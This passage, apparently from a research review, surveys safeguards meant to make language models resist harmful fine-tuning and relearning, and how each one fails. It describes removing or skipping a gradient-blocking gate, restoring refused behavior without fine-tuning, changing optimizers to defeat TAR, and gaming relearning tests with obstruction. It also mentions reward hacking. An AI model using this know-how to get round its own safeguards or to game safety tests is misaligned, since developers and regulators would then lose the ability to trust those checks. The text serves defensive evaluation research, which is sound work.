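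After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat reportedly gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80% of harmful requests, while the SDD version gave no such answers. Harmful fine-tuning also cut the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0 to 29.3 and its score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.0 to 13.8. But Chen, Lu and colleagues do not report how much ability the unprotected model lost under the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the loss SDD caused.

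Later tests suggest that an attacker can avoid most of this damage. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful attack settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Under this limit, average harmfulness after malicious attacks on SDD models was within 0.04 of the unprotected level, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

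A related method, *CTRAP* (2025), had a similar problem. It simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting weights to produce a fixed, useless output. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B on harmful data at their highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Neither they nor Hossain and colleagues tested SEAM.

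### Was the behavior gone?

If harmful training reliably ruins a model, an attacker has less reason to try it. But the damage doesn't show what the model had learned beforehand. A model that had never learned a harmful behavior would still have a gradient on harmful text, and a trainer could make that gradient oppose the one on benign text. Harmful training could then ruin this model too.

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported restoring refused behavior in SEAM and TAR models without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of harmful requests from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. Wang and colleagues tested a similar kind of attack in their appendix, and it succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the unprotected model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate evaluation, also found that a self-destructive version of Llama-3.2-1B was brittle without any further training.

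This is better evidence that the behavior was present than a successful relearning test would be, because no retraining could have taught these models the answers. The knowledge must already have been in their weights, and Kuo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. SEAM's opposed gradients may obstruct relearning, but they leave the underlying behavior in place.

Resistance to gradients and absence of the behavior are therefore separate properties. SEAM can make a model resist gradients without removing the behavior. The model described earlier, with zero information in its output, no longer showed the behavior but could relearn it in one step. A developer who wants both properties has to test for each.

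Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called ART, which borrows TAR's strategy of simulating the attack during training. ART applies a simulated attack that involves no fine-tuning to a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights to make the attacked copy worse at predicting harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under the attack without fine-tuning.

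| Model | Existing safeguard | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | None added | 93 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-1B | SEAM | 80 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-1B | TAR | 76 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 99 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SEAM | 98 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAR | 83 | 67 |

On Gemma, adding ART raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% with no other safeguard and from 3% to 9% with SEAM, but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% with TAR.

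On Llama, fine-tuning succeeded on about 77% of harmful requests, and ART alone did not lower that rate. Again, resistance to one kind of attack did not bring resistance to the other. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%, the best result in the comparison, but 67% of requests still succeeded without any fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will probably require removing the harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

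## A layer that blocks gradients from harmful examples

SEAM and TAR train a model's weights so that later harmful training goes badly. *Gradient Immunity* instead describes a component inside the model that discards the gradient from any training example it classifies as harmful, so the weights before it get no update from that example. The component is designed to obstruct harmful training, and the model keeps whatever harmful abilities it already had.

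### A cubic layer and its null space

A language model is a stack of Transformer blocks, each of which outputs a vector, called the hidden state, for every token. The safeguard comes after the last block. To build it, the developer runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and looks for directions in which none of their hidden states has a component. These directions form the common null space of the harmful examples. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, the fixed matrix W = VVᵀ keeps the part of a hidden state h that lies in the space and removes the rest, so hW is zero for the harmful examples.

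The cubic layer outputs

O(h) = (hWhᵀ) h

The factor s = hWhᵀ is a single number, the squared length of the part of h in the null space, so the layer rescales h without changing its direction. Because h appears three times in the formula, doubling h makes the output eight times as long.

A cubic function is almost flat near zero. The derivative of x³ is 3x², which is 3 at x = 1 but only 0.0003 at x = 0.01. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to h is

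2(G · h) hW + sG

Both terms are zero when hW is zero.

Suppose the hidden state h has two numbers and all harmful examples lie along the first axis. The null space is then the second axis, and the layer turns (a, b) into b² · (a, b). If G is (1, 1), the gradient that reaches h is (1, 5) for a harmless example at (1, 1), (0.0001, 0.0203) for a harmful example at (1, 0.01), and zero for a harmful example at exactly (1, 0).

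### The adapter undoes the shrinking

On its own, the cubic layer would ruin the model, because the rest of the computation needs h and receives sh. An inverse adapter placed after it restores h. If y = sh, then yWyᵀ = s³, so

h = y · (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

In the example, the layer turns (1, 0.01) into (0.0001, 0.000001). The adapter computes yWyᵀ = 10⁻¹², raises it to the power −1/3 to get 10,000, and multiplies y by the result to recover (1, 0.01). On 500 harmless samples, the most likely next token always matched the original model's.

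The adapter also restores the gradient. The layer and the adapter together return h unchanged, so by the chain rule a gradient of (1, 1) at the adapter's output reaches h as (1, 1), for both the harmful and the harmless example. The adapter fails only when s is exactly zero, because the layer turns every such hidden state into zero and nothing can recover the original.

The paper says that the cubic layer "entirely" produces the blocking, but the version its designers tested has an additional rule. It computes the ratio

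r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero whenever r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. This gate must be what blocks training. A developer could delete the cubic layer and the adapter, keep the gate, and get the same protection.

### Setting the threshold

Each new harmful example can remove some of the directions in an exact null space, until none are left. In the tests, the most examples that still left an exact null space ranged from 13 to 91, depending on the model and dataset. The designers wanted to use 100, so they chose the directions in which the harmful hidden states were smallest instead of zero. This makes r(h) small for harmful examples, and the developer has to decide how small it needs to be.

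For the main tests, the designers set τ to the largest ratio among all the harmful examples they had, then fixed it for release. The gate therefore blocks all of those examples, along with any harmless example whose ratio is at or below τ. Harmless examples with ratios above τ can still train the model, and their share of all harmless examples is the safe pass rate.

The attack fine-tuned the last five Transformer blocks with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00004. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the attack. Among the three rival defenses, *Antibody* (2026) did best in four of the six settings, and Booster, an older method, did best on HarmfulBench. *Antibody* first trains the model so that its loss on harmful examples is flat.

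| Model | Harmful data | Before | After, unprotected | After, best rival | After, gate | Safe pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmfulBench | 5 | 29 | 9 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmfulBench | 4 | 37 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
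| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 7 | 3.5 | 69 |

The rates before and after the attack match exactly because the training left the model unchanged, apart from any weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights). The gate recognized every example and came after every block under attack, so all those blocks received a gradient of zero. For JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, the designers used the same 100 examples to build the layer and to attack the model. For BeaverTails, they set the threshold on a collection that included the attacker's data. The test therefore confirms that the gate closes on examples the developer already has.

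Harmful examples that were not used to build the gate are harder to block. In the BeaverTails test on Qwen, such examples still tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so the gate should catch many of them. But its designers warn that small changes in the format of the data can defeat it, and that any harmful examples that get through gradually shift the hidden states it depends on.

Training on harmless data can also shift them. The designers trained the protected Qwen model on harmless data that differed from the calibration data. At a learning rate of 0.00004, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples but let through only 59% of harmless ones. At 0.0003, it blocked none of the harmful examples. An attacker could presumably open the gate this way and then train on harmful data, although a rate that high might also damage the model.

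### If the layer can come out

The defense depends on the safeguard staying in the model. *Gradient Immunity* considers a release in which anyone can train most of the weights, while the provider protects a small component by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with the surrounding computation. The paper excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain this component, arguing that they require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

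That is hard to accept for the version tested. The layer and the adapter return h unchanged, so deleting them along with the gate leaves the original model with all its abilities and no protection. Like merging pairs of matrices to undo SpecDef, this would take no retraining. An attacker could also leave everything in place and skip the gate on the backward pass. The paper assumes that attackers fully control their training software and dismisses some other defenses for that reason, yet the gate is itself a step in how the software computes gradients. The gate also doesn't protect weights that come after it, such as the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, and the attack in the tests did not train those weights.

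The proposed remedy is to train a single new block to replace both the adapter and the next Transformer block, so that the adapter can't be removed on its own. The designers call this a preliminary feasibility check and do not measure how much effort removal would take. In the models they tested, the adapter follows the last Transformer block, so there is no next block to combine it with.

If the assumption fails, the method resists relearning only because the gate takes effort to find and remove. If the assumption holds, for example because the provider runs all fine-tuning on its own servers, the gate may be more elaborate than necessary. Such a provider could leave harmful examples out of the training data, which has nearly the same effect as discarding their gradients.

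### Removing one component of the gradient

The gate discards an example's entire gradient. A milder intervention would remove only the part that points toward the unwanted behavior and let the model learn from the rest. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this while studying defensive training, which is meant to keep a model from acquiring a bad trait in its training data.

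One such method, preventative steering, adds a persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. The vector is the difference between the average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that show its opposite. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the method as supplying a constant amount of the trait, so that the weights need to change less to produce it. Inoculation prompting does something similar with prompts that ask for the trait, which are used only during training.

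Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers and had another language model score its new answers for evil from 0 to 100. At the start of ordinary training, gradient descent pushed the activations slightly toward the persona vector. Steering reversed the push, probably because it supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data. Inoculation prompts reduced the push to about zero.

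To test whether this push mattered, the researchers edited the gradient at every token in all 28 layers. If g is the direction of gradient descent and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the component along the trait is (g · v)v. They either subtracted this component or forced it to point toward or away from the trait. For example, if v = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), subtracting the component gives (0, 4) and forcing it away from the trait gives (−3, 4). The table shows evil scores after one pass through the data.

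| Defense | Gradient unedited | Component removed | Forced away | Forced toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

Without any defense, removing the component left the model almost exactly as evil as before. Forcing the model away from the trait nearly prevented the evil answers, while the same edits along a random direction made little difference. So the direction affects learning, but blocking it does not stop the model from acquiring the trait. Actively pushing against the trait works for a while, but when the researchers continued for three passes, it drove the activations so far that the model's answers became incoherent.

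Part of the reason is that training changes activations only through the weights, and the same weights affect many directions. Grant and colleagues derive the relationship, which in a simplified form multiplies g by a matrix before it becomes a change in the activations. Suppose that matrix is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | 1 | 0.5 |
| | 0.5 | 1 |

After removal, g is (0, 4), but the activations move in the direction (2, 4). They still move toward the trait even though the gradient has no component along the trait direction. The model may also express evil through directions the persona vector misses. The experiment does not show which of these happened.

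This result counts against any claim that a behavior cannot return because its main direction is blocked. It doesn't refute the gate, which blocks the entire gradient of a recognized example from reaching the earlier weights.

### When one direction is enough

Fine-tuning has bypassed other local obstacles. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the lower 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a range they had identified by restoring refusals in a compromised model. With those layers frozen, the model kept refusing after training on ten harmful examples, but training on 100 cut refusals from over 90% to about zero.

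In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the blocked behavior was refusal. They edited the weights of five chat models to suppress the direction associated with refusing, which lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset, in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, raised the rate to 61% but reversed less than 1% of the edit. The models had evidently recovered the behavior by some other route, which the researchers did not trace. Reinforcement learning on different data left the rate at 7%, so recovery depended on how the models were trained.

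Blocking one direction can work, however. Training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. To prevent this, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, ran the training once, found the dominant direction of change in each weight matrix, and then retrained the original model with that direction removed from every weight gradient. The hostility disappeared, and the model kept 98% of what ordinary training had achieved on the coding task. When the training data was bad medical advice, the same method reduced misaligned answers about fivefold.

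They removed the direction from the gradients of the weights, whereas Grant and colleagues removed it from the gradients of the activations, which may account for some of the difference. The training data probably matter more. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile about everything else, so blocking the hostility hardly interferes with the task. When every training answer is evil, the model cannot fit the data well without learning to give evil answers, and gradient descent will teach it to do so in whatever way the block still allows. A relearning test is like the evil dataset because the tester trains the model on the behavior that the safeguard is supposed to keep out.

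## Relearning delay as a training target

Most of the safeguards so far were meant to keep a harmful ability out of a model, and their designers used slow relearning to judge whether they had succeeded. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) makes slow relearning the goal. Tran and Woo define a score for how slowly a model relearns forgotten data and build an unlearning method to maximize it. They treat a high score as evidence that the data no longer influence the model. But obstructing relearning can also raise the score, so a method designed to maximize it may obstruct relearning instead of removing the data's influence.

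### Measuring the delay

Relearning convergence delay is the area under the error curve while a model relearns. If E(t) is the model's error on the forgotten data after relearning for time t, and E* is the error of a model fully trained on those data, then

delay = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt

In their experiments with image classifiers, Tran and Woo measure the area under the error curve by adding up the error rate over 100 passes through the forgotten data. A model that recovers at once scores close to 0, and one that never gets an image right scores about 100. In one comparison, a model that had only received further training on the retain set scored 4.32, and a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data scored 44.91. Because the score uses the whole curve, it does not depend on an arbitrary accuracy threshold, as a count of steps to recovery does. It still depends on the optimizer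 and the learning rate.

### From the measure to a method

The theory covers plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. Let λ₁ be the highest curvature in any direction and λ_d the lowest. Their ratio, κ = λ₁/λ_d, is the condition number, and a high value means a long, narrow valley. At a learning rate of 1/λ₁, each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the excess loss, which is the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. After t steps, the remaining share is therefore at most e^(−t/κ). The area under that curve is κ, so

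delay ≤ κ · (L₀ − L*)

where L₀ is the loss on the forgotten data before relearning and L* is the lowest possible loss. Tran and Woo assume that the condition number only falls during training, which lets them use its starting value for the whole run.

The formula suggests two ways to increase the delay: make the model worse on the forgotten data, or raise the condition number. The resulting method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, attempts both. At each step, it replaces the weights θ with

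αθ + (1 − α)ε − η · g(retain) + cη · g(forget)

Here ε is a fresh set of random weights, η is the learning rate, and the two g terms are the gradients of the loss on the retain set and the forget set. The retain term preserves the model's other abilities. The forget term raises the loss on the forgotten data and has a small coefficient, c = 0.01. Mixing in random weights is meant to raise the condition number, because untrained networks usually have higher condition numbers than trained ones. The classifier experiments used α = 0.9999 or 0.99999.

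The argument has a gap because the formula gives only an upper limit on the delay, and raising that limit does not force the delay to rise. Someone defending a model needs a lower limit. The random mixing also mostly shrinks the weights, whereas Tran and Woo say that enough repetitions turn them into those of a newly initialized network. Each step draws new random numbers, which mostly cancel out over time, so with α = 0.9999 and no gradients, the weights would settle at about 0.7% of their normal initial size.

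Shrinking the weights may still remove some of what the model learned from the forgotten data, although the objective does not require this. After 10,000 steps, only 37% of an old weight is left unless the retain set's gradients rebuild it, and those gradients do not directly rebuild what was useful only for the forgotten data.

In the two-weight example, rewriting weight A alone raises the condition number from 1 to 10,000 without changing anything the model has learned. At the theory's prescribed learning rate, the relearning delay rises from 1 to about 2,500.

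### Results under gradient descent and Adam

Tran and Woo tested the method on two kinds of image classifier and three image collections. In one test, a classifier had to forget a random half of its training images from TinyImageNet. They compared it with a classifier retrained without those images, using accuracy on three sets of images and the result of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. The average difference was 0.026 to 0.031 for the three versions of their method and 0.066 to 0.118 for four other methods.

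Their models also had long delays when relearning with plain gradient descent on small batches. The retrained classifier had the longest delay in nearly every setting, so the other delays were mostly short enough for removal to explain. The methods ranked mostly the same at three learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

The image generator Stable Diffusion gave a different result. Tran and Woo added their two components to the existing unlearning methods ESD and SalUn to stop the generator from producing nudity. They retrained each version on the unwanted images with Adam, because plain gradient descent does not train this model well. The table shows the share of images that a detector classified as nude before relearning, and the delay during relearning.

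| Method | Nudity before relearning | Delay under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 0.415 | 526.7 |
| ESD with noise | 0.224 | 524.1 |
| ESD with both | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| SalUn with gradient ascent | 0.337 | 523.8 |
| SalUn with noise | 0.272 | 525.4 |
| SalUn with both | 0.250 | 506.5 |

Every addition made relearning slightly faster, although most reduced nudity before relearning. After relearning, all versions produced images much like those of the original generator. Tran and Woo conclude that their models and the older ones are about equally vulnerable under Adam, and list this as a limitation. In their abstract, however, they claim resistance to relearning for image generation as well as classification.

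The model and the task changed along with the optimizer, so the experiment does not prove that the optimizer made the difference. Retraining the classifiers with Adam would have been a cleaner test, but the paper reports no such result. Still, a method designed to maximize relearning delay failed to increase it in the only experiment that used an optimizer commonly used for large models.

### Goodhart's law

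Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in relearning tests.

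Regressional Goodhart is the overestimate that comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 unlearning methods that each withstand 300 steps of retraining on average, with chance differences between runs that have a standard deviation of 100 steps. The best of the 20 results will average about 487 steps, but repeated runs of the winning method will average 300. More runs per method would average out this luck, but obstruction slows relearning in every run, so a developer who picks the method with the longest delay would still be selecting for obstruction as well as removal.

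In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Relearning delay probably tracks removal fairly well up to the delay of a model that never had the information, but not beyond it. Developers could stay within the useful range by matching the never-taught model's delay instead of maximizing delay. But a model with half the behavior removed and the other half obstructed could still hit that target.

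The damage from training on relearning delay depends on how far delay can stray from the goal of removing the behavior. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps between measure and goal are not too rare. Their theorem is not about relearning, but the comparison is worrying because removal can add only a limited amount of delay, while obstruction can multiply it by thousands. An extremely long delay is therefore probably mostly obstruction, and could also do harm if it leads a developer to release a model that still has the behavior.

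Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version "metric manipulation" and compare it to a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Removing a behavior slows relearning, but training can also slow relearning while leaving the behavior in place. SpecDef is an almost pure case because it changes how the model trains without changing its answers. Tran and Woo's method also targets the delay directly by trying to raise the condition number, although shrinking the weights may have other effects.

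Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. In the usual example, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Relearning tests could create a similar incentive. If a regulator allowed the release of any model that resisted 1,000 steps of retraining, a company could apply SpecDef in under a minute, and its model would pass if the test counted a collapse during retraining as resistance.

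### Obstruction without deliberate gaming

Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers may have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. None of the cases so far shows that anyone did this deliberately. Tran and Woo published the Adam results that weakened the case for their own method, and TAR's designers reported that LoRA attacks broke it.

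Training can produce obstruction even when the developer wants removal, because obstruction is often the easier way to lower the training loss. Suppose a training program rewards long relearning delays and penalizes any loss of ability on the retain set. Removing a body of knowledge often damages related abilities and so incurs the penalty, while raising the curvature, as SpecDef does, need not damage anything. An optimizer following the gradient of this combined objective will therefore tend toward obstruction wherever it can reach it.

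*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) draws a similar distinction for language models trained to score well with an imperfect automatic judge. Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that actively manipulates the judge, and the models studied were not capable enough to do so. According to the paper, causal Goodhart should look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. For example, a judge might favor long answers because good answers are often long, and training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

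Keeping a test secret helps against deliberate gaming, because people have to know what the test is to game it. Secrecy helps less against unintended obstruction, which can carry over to a secret test that resembles the attacks used in training. Detecting unintended obstruction requires a test that gives different results for obstructed models and models that have lost the behavior.

### The gap between reported and outside-tested resistance

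If developers often optimize for their own tests, their methods should look weaker when other people test them. That fits the gap mentioned earlier between the thousands or tens of thousands of examples in developers' reports and the several hundred steps in outside tests. Casper and colleagues add that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Models trained with longer-lasting methods tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

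The gap is real but smaller than it looks from these figures, because one is in examples and the other is in steps. A step normally uses a batch of examples. With 16 per step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which is not far from "several hundred". Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they repeat the comparison, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. For TAR, both figures are in steps, with up to 5,000 in its designers' first report and 1,000 in the outside tests.

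The gap probably has several causes. Developers publish their best methods, which favors lucky results, and they tune those methods against attacks they know about. Outside testers can then choose an attack that targets weaknesses in the finished defense. They may also prefer to test defenses with surprisingly strong claims, in which case the gap could be smaller for the average defense.

Hossain and colleagues isolated the effect of tuning on two methods, Booster and a version of TAR. Booster trains a model so that a simulated harmful step helps the attacker less. For each method, they tried 30 combinations of settings and kept the one that best withstood a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They then searched again for the most effective weak and strong attacks on the tuned models.

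Tuning the defenses helped against the weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, for example, tuning Booster lowered harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defense, tuned or not, on every model, so a low score under the weak attack did not predict a low score under a stronger one.

### Taking the worst case over many attacks

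TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, makes it harder to make a defense look good by choosing a convenient attack. It tests 21 models, including five with added defenses, against nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one optimizes the numerical representation of the prompt without changing any weights. For each model and fine-tuning attack, the benchmark tries 40 combinations of settings, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and up to 1,024 steps. It reports the most harmful result that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

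For every model, the worst attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. One attack was the worst in 14 of the 21 cases. It trained models on harmful requests presented as educational, paired with answers that began with a warning.

Searching this widely gets past defenses that work only at one learning rate or against one kind of data. The limit on lost ability keeps attacks that break the model from counting as successes. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model can also score low on harmfulness without a safeguard. A small Qwen model without any defense scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for a larger one, because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. The two models refused about equally often.

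The benchmark could still miss some kinds of obstruction, because its main search always uses AdamW and does not vary the warm-up, even though changing the warm-up helped defeat TAR. Hossain and colleagues tried two other optimizers in a side experiment and found that AdamW remained the best choice, but they tested only an ordinary Llama model with no added defense. The best optimizer for an ordinary model may not be the best for a model built to resist AdamW, so this result does not justify leaving the others out. A developer who tuned a defense against AdamW could do well on the benchmark and still be vulnerable to a different optimizer.

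### Scoring the whole retraining run

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that tracks safety and ability throughout an attack. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model answers incorrectly, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two:

score = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

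The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. Each attack lasts 500 steps, with a measurement every 100.

Multiplying safety by capability at each point prevents a developer from passing off a broken model as a safe one. If safety is 0.9 but capability has fallen to 0.1, the product is only 0.09. TAR came last among eleven models, with a score of 0.145, because its average capability was just 0.144. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. It probably failed to give a valid answer to many of them. Hossain and colleagues found the same kind of failure on MMLU-Pro, where the released TAR model left out the required answer letter in 22% of its responses.

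Using the whole run also rates a safeguard that lasts 400 steps above one that fails after 50, even if both models end up in the same state. But the score also depends on how much the model knew before the attack, so it does not measure resistance alone. Phi-3-mini, a small model with no special defense against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected synthetic training data may be responsible.

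They say that the scores stay stable when the attack changes and therefore seem to capture properties of the models themselves. The evidence for this is thin. They varied the attack data, and for one model they also changed the batch size from 8 to 4, which lowered its score from 0.314 to 0.292. That drop is more than four times the gap between their best defended Llama model (0.321) and an undefended one (0.316). All the attacks used AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002, although the optimizer and learning rate are the settings that have mattered most in earlier cases.

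The score therefore penalizes obstruction that breaks a model, but it can still be high if the obstruction prevents the model from changing at all. Suppose a developer suppresses a model's answers about biological weapons and then adds a gate that discards every gradient from the attacker's data. Safety and capability would both stay at their starting values throughout the attacker's training run, so the model would get an excellent score even though it kept all of its knowledge about biological weapons.

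### Withholding attacks from developers

Another repair is to let developers use some attacks during development while an outside tester withholds others for the final evaluation. The withheld attacks should differ from the development attacks in more than the random seed, for example in the optimizer, warm-up, training data or type of weight change. Casper and colleagues note that designers who train against simulated tampering use only a narrow class of attacks. Testing on withheld attacks would show whether the protection extends beyond that class.

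Keeping the test attacks hidden prevents developers from tuning a defense to them. It also avoids the weakness of the gradient-masking checklist, which was a fixed public list. Parametric Noise Injection passed every check on it and still masked its gradients. But the benefit shrinks if developers can submit many versions. With 20 submissions, the best score will again be partly luck, and developers learn a little about the hidden attacks from each result. Testers can limit submissions and replace old attacks with new ones, but every additional run uses more of their budget. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant, so a tester could easily spend the budget on several versions of the same attack.

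Keeping the test attacks secret does little against obstruction that works on almost any fine-tuning. SpecDef doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's data, so at a high enough setting it could pass a large set of hidden fine-tuning attacks. It would fail if the tester also tried merging the edited matrices with their neighbors. A tester can check an evaluation for this weakness by adding a control model that is known to have the behavior and whose weights have been edited to obstruct retraining. If the control scores better than the same model without the edit, the evaluation is rewarding obstruction.

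## Filtered training data: relearning when the knowledge was never taught

The models in the earlier cases had learned the unwanted behavior or knowledge before anyone tried to suppress it. A developer can instead leave the relevant material out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. If the resulting model learns the material slowly, a plain explanation is that it was never taught it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models and attacked them with more fine-tuning than they could find in any comparable study.

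### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without the expert biology knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. They had a language model extract technical terms from papers on hazardous subjects and kept 6,178 of them. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering in both stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

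The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the keyword search flags. The weak filter uses the classifier during the last tenth of training, which contains more scientific text. On a labeled test set, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore discards a lot of harmless biology text and probably still lets a little hazardous material through.

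The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model answered correctly. "Guessable" questions are the 405 of 1,273 that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
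| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

Random guessing would score 25%, and most of the filtered models' advantage over that probably came from cues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the full benchmark. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance. General knowledge hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one.

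### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

The main attack trained each model on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to redirect its internal activations on hazardous text.

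Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The unchanged scores are better evidence that the knowledge is absent than slow relearning is, because they don't depend on how fast the model trains. TAR and RepNoise failed the same kind of test when training on harmless data brought back what they had suppressed.

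Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker may need hardly any hazardous data to retrain an obstructed model, but must supply the missing knowledge if the model never learned the subject.

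### What filtering did not prevent

A filtered model can still get the missing knowledge from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each question. The filtered models did well because they could still use a passage on a subject missing from their training data. A filtered model with a search tool could presumably do the same. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

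Filtering also seems to work poorly on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and its refusals were easier to get around with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for tendencies that a model can show without any special knowledge. Reward hacking is probably closer to a tendency, because a model that can program and read a test file has most of what it needs to cheat, even if it has never seen an example of cheating.

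### The learning-rate sweep

Most of the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* comes from one learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues retrained the strongly filtered model and a series of unlearned models at several rates. They trained on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six per step, and tested on 255 others. The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy over three runs. Where that average was the full 510 steps, the table gives the final accuracy instead. All the models except the filtered one are versions of Llama with eight billion weights.

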